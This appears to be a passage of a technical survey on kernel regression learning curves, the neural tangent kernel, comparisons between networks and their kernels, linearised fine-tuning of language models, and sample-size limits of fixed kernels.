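Simon and colleagues credit the formula for the test error to Peter Sollich, who derived it in 2001 for Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian counterpart of kernel regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, extended his method to arbitrary targets and to the error on each mode. They calculated how the solution changes when one more example is added. This change is a ratio of two random quantities, and they approximated its average by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. They obtained the same equations with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data. Canatar and colleagues used the replica method for noisy labels, treating the kernel's features as Gaussian.

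Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, used random matrix theory instead. They assumed Gaussian observations and proved error bounds for finite n. Their bound on the error in the variance is small only if δ is well above √n times the average of K(x, x), so it covers strongly regularised regression and excludes interpolation. They also found a way to estimate the test error from the training set alone:

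n‖(K + δI)⁻¹y‖² / (trace of (K + δI)⁻¹)².

Statisticians call this formula generalised cross-validation. It needs no eigenfunctions or held-out labels. In tests with Gaussian kernels of several widths, its estimates closely matched the measured error on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from Higgs, a particle-physics data set.

Simon and colleagues needed only linear algebra, because the exact budget determines κ. They too replaced the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables.

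That replacement is not accurate for any real kernel. On a circle, for instance, cos(a) determines cos(2a), so these features are not independent. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) summarises the mathematical proofs, which show that the equations become exact if the features are independent and Gaussian or nearly so, and if n and the number of modes in each range of eigenvalues grow in proportion. No real data set meets these conditions. The approximation can fail, as it did for the one-dimensional Laplace kernel in the previous section, where the formula put the noise error 50% too high. The evidence for its accuracy on real data is therefore experimental.

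### Tests on images and wide networks

To apply the equations to real data, Canatar and colleagues treated the whole data set, training and test images together, as the input distribution. They diagonalised its kernel matrix, projected the labels onto the eigenvectors and put the results into the formula. This tests the equations when the spectrum is known, but not whether one could forecast the error from a small sample.

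For the two-layer NTK, Canatar and colleagues predicted the learning curves for telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s in MNIST and compared them with averages over 50 random training sets. They did the same for a Gaussian kernel on all of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with clean labels and with added noise of variance 0.5. The plotted predictions follow the measured averages closely, even for training sets of only a few examples, although the paper gives no percentage error. Results from individual small training sets vary widely around the average. With noisy labels, the error rose to a peak before falling, and the peak came from variance between training sets, as the formula predicted.

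They also trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25-dimensional inputs, at several noise levels. Kernel regression with the NTK matched the theory throughout. The network matched it only up to a certain sample size, beyond which the random initial weights added error because the network's width was finite. Simon and colleagues found good agreement on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 for much narrower networks, with four hidden layers of 500 units. The networks were fully connected, and both groups chose settings in which kernel theory should apply.

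The equations also predict how training time and data interact. A ridge δ has roughly the same effect as stopping training at time t = n/δ. Let κ_0 be the value of κ without a ridge. Simon and colleagues show that, for power-law eigenvalues, κ is about 1/t when t is well below 1/κ_0, so adding examples at a fixed training time hardly changes the test error. When t is well above 1/κ_0, κ stays near κ_0, and only more data reduces the error. Kernel ridge regression on two-class MNIST switched between these regimes at the predicted time. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, produced curves of the same shape on CIFAR-10, but Simon and colleagues did not predict them from the network's own kernel, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

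Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, derive equations for gradient training directly instead of using the ridge as a stand-in for time. In these equations, the modes affect one another only through a shared memory of past errors and the shared statistics of an effective noise. The equations also assume Gaussian features.

### Exponents with and without label noise

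When the eigenvalues and coefficients follow power laws, the equations give a simple rule for the slope of the learning curve. Let λ_i = i^(−b) and c_i² = i^(−(1+sb)), the borderline case of the source condition with exponent s. Without a ridge, the budget of n units goes mostly to the first n or so modes, and κ is of order n^(−b). Without noise, the error is roughly the sum of c_i² over i > n, which is of order n^(−sb). As before, the rate saturates at s = 2 and stays at n^(−2b) for larger s.

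*Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) works out how noise changes the learning curve. Without a ridge, the excess risk falls as n^(−sb), then levels off at the order of the noise variance σ². With the best ridge at each n, it keeps falling but eventually slows to the minimax rate n^(−sb/(sb+1)) for s up to 2. On the circle, with b = 2 and s = 1, doubling the data cuts the error to 25% of its previous value in the noiseless regime and to 63% in the noisy one.

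The noisy regime begins at roughly the n where n^(−sb) equals σ². In the circle example with σ² = 0.0001, this is n = 100, ignoring constants. Smaller samples also have noisy labels, but the noise spreads over many weak modes and adds little error. If the noise and sb are both small, realistic data sets may be too small to reach the noisy regime.

Cui and colleagues traced the steeper-than-minimax learning curves reported in several studies to the use of clean labels. They found that when the target's coefficients follow the power law exactly and the labels are noisy, the typical exponent equals the minimax exponent. The steeper curves had sometimes been explained instead by typical targets being easier than the worst case. The derivation takes the number of features to infinity before n, which the team acknowledges is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with the result.

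They then estimated b and s from kernel matrices and labels, without using the learning curves. The last two columns of the table below follow from these estimates.

| Data | Kernel | b | s | Exponent without noise | Exponent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | Polynomial, degree 5 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, odd or even | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
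| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or coat | Polynomial, degree 5 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the first row, halving the error takes about 7 times as much data without noise and 14 times as much with it. The measured curves agreed well with the predicted slopes. On Fashion-MNIST without a ridge, a single curve showed both the initial fall and the plateau when the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1. The evidence is weaker with the best ridge. The slope predicted for noisy data seemed to appear on MNIST, but Fashion-MNIST showed only the noiseless slope, and on the superconductor data the two slopes were too close to tell apart.

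None of these values of b can be a true asymptotic exponent. A polynomial kernel has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel on bounded data with a smooth density eventually decay faster than any power law. The fits describe the range of modes that matters at these sample sizes, so they can predict the learning curve's slope at those sizes but don't justify extrapolating it.

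A curve of loss against training steps cannot test a prediction about the number of examples, n, because the step-size rule can change the exponent for training time, t, without changing the exponent for n. With unlimited data, gradient flow reduces the error as t^(−s). *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that fixing the length of every gradient step changes this to t^(−2s/(1−s)) when s is below 1, until the steps become unstable. For s = 0.3, the exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.86.

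### Eigenvalues from the data covariance

The tests so far required the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on the actual images, and computing these usually means diagonalising a large matrix. Karkada and colleagues found a formula for both that needs only the covariance matrix of the inputs. It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. These include the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the NTK of fully connected networks.

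1. Find the principal components of the inputs, the uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Let γ_j be the variance along component j, and let z_j be the input's coordinate along it divided by √γ_j.
2. For inputs of typical length, write the kernel as a power series in the inner product, Σ a_m (x·x′)^m/m!.
3. Choose a degree m_j for each component, and let m be the total. The eigenfunction is the product of the polynomials h_(m_j)(z_j), and its eigenvalue is a_m times the product of the γ_j^(m_j).

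The h's are Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian variable. The first three are z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6.

One example uses variances of 0.5 and 0.1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 2, for which each extra degree divides a_m by 4.

| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue relative to the constant function |
|---|---|
| z_1 | 0.125 |
| z_2 | 0.025 |
| h_2(z_1) | 0.0156 |
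| z_1 z_2 | 0.0031 |
| h_3(z_1) | 0.0020 |
| h_2(z_2) | 0.0006 |

A cubic function of the strong direction has a larger eigenvalue than a quadratic function of the weak one, so kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn the cubic function. Because the eigenvalues of different degrees overlap in this way, the kernel's eigenvalues on photographs decline gradually, as noted earlier.

Hermite polynomials arise because each term of the series is much smaller than the one before. The constant term is the largest, so the first eigenfunction is nearly constant. The linear functions come next. The quadratic eigenfunction must be uncorrelated with the constant, which for Gaussian inputs gives z² − 1. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, the formula becomes exact for a Gaussian kernel as its width grows. They proved the same for any kernel that depends only on the inner product,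 as the ratio a_(m+1)/a_m tends to zero for all m.

Neither theorem covers the ReLU NTK or the Laplace kernel. Because both have a kink, their coefficients a_m eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues diverge. Karkada and colleagues usually truncate the series at a degree between 5 and 10, where it still approximates these kernels well.

On real data, they found that the formula needs three conditions.

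- The series must fall quickly, with γ_1 a_(m+1) much smaller than a_m. For a Gaussian kernel, this means that the kernel is wide compared with the data.
- If the kernel has a kink, the inputs must have nearly equal lengths. This requires a high effective dimension, (Σγ_j)²/Σγ_j², and about 20 is enough for the Laplace kernel. The Gaussian kernel does not need this condition.
- The inputs must be close enough to Gaussian, a requirement that Karkada and colleagues leave informal.

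### Predictions for photographs and failures on simpler data

Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves for kernel regression on three image datasets: CIFAR-5m, which has more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10; SVHN, which has photographed house numbers; and ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The targets were either single Hermite polynomials or real labels, such as vehicles versus animals in CIFAR-5m or even versus odd digits in SVHN. The predictions matched the measured error, including its constant factors. The researchers also correctly predicted how many ImageNet examples regression with the Laplace kernel needed to reduce the error on various polynomials to 0.5.

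The covariance matters a great deal, since predictions that treated the images as isotropic Gaussian inputs were clearly wrong. Diagonalising a kernel matrix of 25,000 images worked for small training sets but became less accurate as the training set size n approached 25,000, because the tail of the estimated spectrum is unreliable.

The method still needs many labelled images. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 to estimate the target's coefficients on up to 30,000 polynomials. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials are correlated, and projecting the target onto each one separately counts some of its variation twice. To prevent this, they made each polynomial uncorrelated with the earlier ones on the sample. The same coefficients can then be used for every rotation-invariant kernel.

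For kernels with a kink, they also had to alter the images. CIFAR-5m has an effective dimension of only about 9. They partly equalised the variances of the principal components and scaled every image to the same length, which raised the effective dimension to about 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels failed. The learning curves they predicted for the ReLU NTK, the kernel most relevant to networks, were for synthetic random targets on images altered in this way, so these curves are weaker evidence about raw photographs with real labels.

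The Hermite formula becomes less accurate as the data get simpler. In a comparison using a Gaussian kernel and 8,000 examples from each data set, its predictions of the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions were less accurate for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, worse for MNIST, and quantitatively wrong for a table of mushroom characteristics. The coordinates along the leading principal components become less Gaussian in the same order. Canatar and colleagues predicted MNIST learning curves accurately from numerically computed eigenfunctions, so the weakness on MNIST is in the Hermite formula and not in the equations that turn a spectrum into a test error.

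For kernel regression itself, spectral theory can predict both the size of the error and the slope of the learning curve, but it does not guarantee that the prediction is accurate. Karkada and colleagues list six approximations between the raw data and the predicted curve, and they leave open the problem of finding a proof that controls the combined error of these approximations on real images.

### The order in which feature-learning networks learn

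The same eigenvalues also predict which targets take longer to learn for some networks outside the kernel regime. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that they learn features. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial, either of Gaussian inputs or of CIFAR-5m images, and training stopped when the squared error fell to 0.1. The first-layer weights grew along the input directions that the target depended on, which confirmed that the networks were learning features.

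The initial NTK's eigenvalue λ for each polynomial, computed from the Hermite formula, predicted the training time well. The time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), whereas networks in the kernel regime need time proportional to λ^(−1). A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times. The relationship held when Karkada and colleagues varied the width, depth, learning rate and batch size. Kernel theory thus correctly predicted the order in which the polynomials were learned, but not the training times. Karkada and colleagues observed the exponent of 1/2 but did not derive it.

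This experiment does not predict the test error of a network trained on a fixed data set. Every training step used a fresh batch of 1,024 examples, so training time and the amount of data grew together, and no network could overfit by reusing examples. Real labels also combine many polynomials, and features learned for one may speed up or slow down learning another. Two networks could learn the same polynomials in the same order and still need very different numbers of examples to reach a given error.

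## Comparing a network with its own kernel on the same data

The most direct test of a kernel explanation is to train a network and its own kernel on the same examples and compare their errors. If the network needs far fewer examples to reach a given error, analysing the kernel cannot fully explain why the network generalises. In a 2022 experiment, a small convolutional network needed about 10 times as much data to halve its error, while its infinite-width NTK needed about 26 times as much. But kernels perform about as well as networks on other tasks, especially when examples are few or training starts from pretrained weights.

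### What a fair comparison requires

A gap in error between a network and a kernel is evidence against the kernel approximation only if the two would agree at infinite width. This rules out comparing the network with an unrelated kernel, such as a well-tuned Gaussian. The comparison also requires the same data, optimiser and stopping rule for both, a parameterisation that has a kernel limit, and a learning rate at which training the kernel converges. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) met these conditions when comparing a network, the empirical NTK at its initial weights, and its infinite-width NTK.

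The network should also start with an output of zero, as the kernel does. Vyas and colleagues used ordinary random weights in their main runs, then tested whether this mattered by subtracting the network's initial output. With 64,000 examples, the test error was 4.12% without the subtraction and 4.15% with it, so the rough initial function, which dominates the theoretical rate for large n, made no visible difference here.

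A comparison at a single sample size can mislead because the models' ranking may change between 500 and 50,000 examples, so Vyas and colleagues also compared scaling exponents. They fitted each learning curve with A(1/n + α)^β, where β is the exponent and α allows the error to level off above zero.

### Dogs, horses and three learning curves

The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, the synthetic image set from the previous section. The network was a Myrtle CNN, a small convolutional network with ReLU units, 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last. All three models were trained by SGD with momentum to minimise squared error on labels of ±1, and training stopped at each model's lowest test error.

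| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at the initial weights | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |

The last column is 2^(1/β), which ignores the floor on the error. The network's measured errors agree with it at first, falling from 15.0% at 500 images to half that at roughly 5,000. The next halving would have taken more than 64,000 images. A straight line between the errors at 500 and 64,000 images has a slope of only 0.27, which is lower than the fitted exponent because the floor accounts for some of the flattening in the fitted formula. The exponents therefore depend on the form of the fit. They also describe classification error, so they are not directly comparable with the theoretical exponents for squared error, such as sb/(sb+1).

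When Vyas and colleagues solved the kernel regressions directly, with the best squared-norm penalty, the test error was higher than with SGD, so poor training by SGD does not seem to explain the gap. They found a similar gap with a five-layer convolutional network trained to tell odd from even house numbers in SVHN. The exponents were 0.19 for the empirical NTK, 0.22 for the infinite NTK and 0.28 for the network.

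### How width and learning rate change the gap

Vyas and colleagues repeated the dog-and-horse experiment with other widths and training settings. The infinite NTK's exponent was 0.213 in every run except the one trained to convergence, where it was 0.219.

| Change to the network or its training | Network's exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 channels in the first layer | 0.276 | 12 times |
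| 1,024 channels in the first layer | 0.279 | 12 times |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 14 times |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 | 30 times |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 | 11 times |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 9 times |
| Training to convergence, 512 channels | 0.292 | 11 times |

Even with 1,024 channels, the network's exponent stayed above the kernel's. The two must agree at infinite width, so a network that beats its infinite NTK must eventually get worse as it widens. Vyas and colleagues observed this with a fixed set of 4,000 images. As the width grew, the empirical NTK's error fell towards that of the infinite NTK, while the network's error fell at first, then rose towards the same value from below. The rise was stronger on SVHN, where a training set of only 1,000 images made it feasible to test widths up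 to 4,096. On these tasks, the network loses its advantage over the kernel in the infinite-width limit, where kernel theorems become exact.

The learning rate matters more for interpreting the result. Most of the theorems in earlier sections assume gradient flow or small steps. With a learning rate 1,000 times lower, the network's exponent fell slightly below the infinite NTK's. A kernel analysis might therefore describe this network well under very small steps but badly under the steps people actually use. Vyas and colleagues left open whether the network's advantage disappears entirely under gradient flow, because testing this at several widths would have taken too much compute.

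They could reach that limit on a synthetic task. Each input had 30 coordinates of ±1 plus Gaussian noise, and the label was the product of the first two coordinates before the noise was added. As the learning rate fell, the network's error levelled off below that of both kernels, although higher learning rates reduced it further. Large steps therefore account for only part of the network's advantage on this task.

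Some theories of finite networks let the NTK change but hold higher derivatives of the network fixed. To test this, Vyas and colleagues added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion at the initial weights. The resulting model still did not match the network's exponent.

### Kernels extracted after training

The empirical NTK computed from a trained network's gradients at its final weights is called the after-kernel. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, extracted its after-kernel and fitted that kernel to the same n images. The resulting error was close to the network's. The change in the kernel thus accounts for the network's advantage, in the sense that regression with the after-kernel reproduces it.

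The after-kernel depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 500 and 1,024,000 images and fitted each after-kernel to 500 images. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew. No kernel frozen at a single stage reproduced the network's learning curve. The learning curves of after-kernels from 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the initial kernel's. This is unsurprising, because these kernels already contain much of the information in the labels, so fitting them to more labelled images improves them little.

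The kernel also kept improving during a single training run. For about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through the data, the network behaved like its initial NTK. Its error then fell below the initial kernel's, and the extracted kernels began to improve at a steady rate on logarithmic axes. Vyas and colleagues found no slowdown before the training error fell below 5%, whereas earlier studies had reported rapid change in the first few epochs followed by a much slower phase.

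Using the after-kernel in a generalisation bound for a fixed kernel is circular, even though its eigenvectors fit the labels very well. The bound assumes that the choice of kernel does not depend on the training labels, but training uses those labels to produce the after-kernel.

An extreme case shows how the bound can fail when the kernel is built from the training labels. Let g be a network that interpolates n labels of ±1, and define a new kernel K(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′). Its matrix on the training inputs is yyᵀ, which has trace n, and g has norm 1 under this kernel. The main term of the earlier bound, (2/n)√(trace · squared norm), is then 2/√n, or 0.009 for 50,000 examples. This value is the same even if the labels are random, in which case the network misclassifies half of all new examples.

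Real after-kernels move partway towards this extreme. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, to predict the sign of the 500th eigenfunction of its initial NTK. Training increased the kernel's alignment with the target far more than its alignment with any other of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions, and the relative alignments of the others hardly changed.

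Splitting the data removes the circularity. One trains the network on one half, extracts its kernel, and fits that kernel to the other half, whose labels were not used to choose it. Vyas and colleagues tried a version of this, using n fresh images for the second fit, and the kernel's error again closely followed the network's. A fixed-kernel bound is valid for the second fit, but it does not explain why training on the first half produced a good kernel, which is the source of the network's advantage.

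### Tasks on which kernels keep up or win

Before 2022, comparisons of accuracy had given mixed results. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) used the NTK in a support vector machine, a kernel method for classification. On a standard collection of small data sets from the UCI repository, it beat the corresponding finite networks and also random forests, the previous best method. In few-shot image classification with transfer learning, a convolutional NTK consistently did better than the usual linear classifier. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) also reported that kernels can match or beat fully connected networks.

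Training set size helps explain these results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained networks and their linearisations on samples of different sizes. Where the network did much better than its linearisation, it was mainly on the larger training sets. With few examples, the network could fit the labels without its weights moving far, so the linear approximation remained more accurate.

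Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found a task on which learning features was harmful. They labelled CIFAR-10 images with the sign of the 400th eigenfunction of a ResNet-18's initial NTK.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linearisation at the initial weights | 92.8% |
| Trained ResNet-18 | 64.7% |
| Linear model with the trained network's kernel | 57.8% |

The network and the linear model with the trained kernel both fitted the training labels much faster than the initial linearisation, but generalised much worse. The kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that did not carry over to new images. The target is artificial, since its construction favours the initial kernel, but the result shows that neither a change in the kernel during training nor growing alignment with the labels is by itself evidence of better generalisation.

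### Measurements on networks from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have measured how the kernel changes in a wider range of networks, but most do not compare its accuracy with the network's. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. They measured the kernel's rotation, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices before and after training, and found that it generally increased with the ratio of depth to width. When this ratio was small, the kernel changed mainly in scale, and rescaling a kernel does not change its minimum-norm interpolant.

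At small ratios, the kernels of convolutional networks rotated substantially more than those of comparable fully connected networks. This is consistent with the older finding that kernels are better substitutes for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones. But the convolutional networks' test accuracy stayed close to 90% in almost all configurations, however much the kernel rotated. Since Matveev and colleagues did not train the kernels, their data do not show how much the rotation helped.

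In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) found that fully connected networks trained on small datasets gradually move towards the kernel regime, starting at a width of about 500 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Beyond this transition, the kernel grew little during training relative to its initial size. The transition also depends on depth, architecture and the amount of data, so width alone does not place large language models in the kernel regime, even though their feed-forward layers are more than ten times as wide as these networks were at the start of the transition (14,336 units in Mistral-7B, for example). The Myrtle CNN with 1,024 channels still had a clearly better exponent than its kernel.

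Measurements on transformers also suggest that the kernel changes during training. In *Spectral Reach* (2026), Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues trained transformers with the Llama 2 architecture on short stories and on predicting the next pixel in CIFAR-5m images. At each stage of training, they computed the average kernel eigenvalue along the directions in which the model still had errors, as a fraction of the sum of all eigenvalues. This value fell by orders of magnitude, as kernel theory predicts when easy modes are learned first. But the sum itself grew throughout training, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel. The sum stayed constant when the researchers trained only the last layer on top of random frozen features. That model is much weaker than the full initial NTK, so the experiment does not measure how well the transformer's own kernel would have performed.

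These measurements make it hard to defend the common assumption that a network trains in the kernel regime because it is overparameterised. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025), for example, makes this assumption about language models, and its conclusions about scaling depend on it.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on a specific task. The empirical NTK for fine-tuning uses the gradients at the pretrained weights, so the kernel already contains features from pretraining. If pretraining did not use the new task's labels, the kernel does not depend on them, which also avoids the circularity, as in the split-data experiment.

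Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks. They turned each task into filling in a missing word. For example, a film review might be followed by "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible". On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel could reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The table gives test accuracy for five of the tasks after training with SGD.

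| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 examples per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| MR, sentiment | 83.2% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 62.1% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC, type of question | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

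The kernel does best on sentiment tasks, where the pretrained model is already accurate and needs little change. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning enters the kernel regime as width grows if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task with the given prompt. They attribute the kernel's failures partly to unnatural prompts, such as the single colon used for TREC. On tasks where the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it reached 16 points without one.

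Good accuracy does not establish that fine-tuning follows kernel dynamics, so Malladi and colleagues also tested how well the linearised model reproduces fine-tuning and how much the kernel changes. Eight tasks consistently passed, but the thresholds were lenient. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's relative change had only to stay below 2, even though doubling every entry gives a change of 1. On QNLI and SNLI, the accuracy gap between the kernel and fine-tuning also widened as the number of examples grew. Two sample sizes are too few to estimate an exponent, but a kernel that keeps up with fine-tuning at 16 examples per class may fall behind at thousands.

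*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) extended the comparison to training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples. The performance of the kernel and the fine-tuned model rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.97 and a small gap between the curves. The small gap is better evidence of agreement than the correlation, since any two curves that rise with more data will be correlated, even if their exponents differ.

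For larger language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its initial value. Cosine similarity can stay high despite important changes if one eigenvalue dominates. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and ten others are 0.03. Replacing the eigenvectors of all ten would still leave the cosine similarity at 0.991. Jacot and colleagues measured a similarly dominant eigenvalue on MNIST, 42 times the second largest. Subtracting the constant component from the kernel matrix before comparing would make the test stricter.

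Penalising the distance from the pretrained weights can also keep fine-tuning closer to its linearisation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) tests this on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy was 79.7% without the penalty and 79.6% with it, so staying near the pretrained weights is compatible with good accuracy. On SST-2, the same penalty reduced the gap from 2.79 to 2.30, but weaker penalties increased it. The most accurate model on SST-2, at 93.0%, had a gap of 3.33, one of the largest.

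### Ranking tasks by difficulty

A kernel that gets the size of the error wrong may still predict which tasks are harder for the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by labelling the same CIFAR-10 images with the signs of different eigenfunctions of the initial NTK. They trained a fully connected network, a LeNet and a ResNet-18 on each task. Both the networks and their linearisations were less accurate on targets with smaller eigenvalues. The ResNet-18 also took longer to fit these targets, and its weights moved further.

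They found the same agreement on tasks in which a single direction in the input determined the label. The networks were much more accurate than their linearisations on these tasks, whereas the linearisations had been more accurate on the eigenfunctions. The kernel correctly predicted the broad order of difficulty in both cases, but that order did not show which model would be more accurate.

The ranking used the alignment between kernel and target, Σ λ_i c_i², which is easier to estimate than the squared norm, Σ c_i²/λ_i, because tiny eigenvalues hardly affect it. For a target of mean square 1, the squared norm is at least the reciprocal of the alignment, so a low alignment implies a large norm. The norm can also be large when the alignment is high. For example, if 99% of the target's mean square lies along a mode with eigenvalue 1 and 1% along a mode with eigenvalue 0.0001, the alignment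 is 0.99 but the squared norm is about 101.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proposed a simpler predictor for fine-tuning, the condition number of the kernel matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest after adding a small constant to both. They computed it from just 32 training examples. With one choice of trainable weights, it fell from 2,320 on CoLA to 451 on SST-2, 39 on Yelp reviews and 9.6 on IMDb reviews, while accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. This evidence covers only four tasks, and the relationship broke down when the choice of weights varied within a task. On Yelp, two choices with condition numbers of 39 and 4,167 gave accuracies of 88.23% and 88.24%. The condition number also doesn't depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a dataset with true labels from the same dataset with random ones.

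## Identifying what a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

A network can need less data than its kernel, and theory explains this best when the target depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so to learn one polynomial of a given degree, it has to learn nearly all polynomials of that degree. A network can use the labels to find the directions the target depends on. The kernel's disadvantage shrinks if the inputs vary most along those directions.

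### Why a fixed kernel spreads its examples thinly

The NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights is rotation-invariant, so when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in R^d, all spherical harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. For d = 1,000, there are 500,499 linearly independent harmonics of degree 2. One of them is (w·x)² minus its mean, which depends on the input only through a single hidden direction w.

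Suppose the target is this function, scaled to mean square 1. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x_i), whose degree-2 parts span at most n of the 500,499 dimensions. The training inputs contain no information about w, so by symmetry this span captures on average at most a fraction n/500,499 of the target's mean square. With 50,000 examples, the mean squared error is therefore at least 0.9 on average. This holds even if the weights are chosen with knowledge of w, so changing the penalty, loss or stopping time cannot lower the bound.

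The actual error is higher, because the kernel also fits polynomials of other degrees. For the two-layer ReLU kernel without noise or a ridge, the learning-curve equations give these approximate values:

| Training examples | Fraction of the target learned | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 500,000 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Learning one quadratic function of one direction thus takes on the order of a million examples.

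Rotation invariance is only part of the cause, since a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights also starts with no preferred direction. The kernel differs in that its features are fixed before it receives any labels, so the labels only determine how to combine them.

### Sample thresholds for each polynomial degree

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this result for large d. If n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), a rotation-invariant kernel can learn at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree k can fit. Kernel ridge regression with a small enough ridge reaches this limit if the kernel's low-degree eigenvalues are not too small. The excess risk is then close to the mean square of the target's components above degree k.

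Unlike a minimax bound, the theorem applies to each individual target. For example, the function x_1³ − 3x_1 depends on only one coordinate, but no fully connected NTK of any depth beats the trivial predictor on it until n is close to order d³. This result does not involve the decay exponent b.

For some targets, a kernel loses little accuracy by missing the higher degrees. One example is a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x), with w of length 1. In high dimensions, about 73% of its variance is linear, 23% has degree 2 and 3% has a higher degree. A kernel trained on many more than d examples but far fewer than d² therefore leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, and one trained on many more than d² leaves about 3%. Removing that last 3% takes on the order of d⁴ examples, because the unit has no degree-3 part. Ghorbani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result that gradient descent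 on a single unit has error of order (d log d)/n with n examples, under technical conditions on the activation. The network's advantage on this target therefore matters most when high accuracy is required.

### How training finds the direction

Suppose the learner fits the quadratic target with a single unit (v·x)², where v has length 1, and let m = v·w be the overlap between v and the hidden direction w. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error is 4(1 − m²). A random v has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. The slope of the error with respect to m is proportional to m, so the overlap grows exponentially from there and becomes large after a time of order log d. Averaging out the sampling noise takes about d examples per unit of time.

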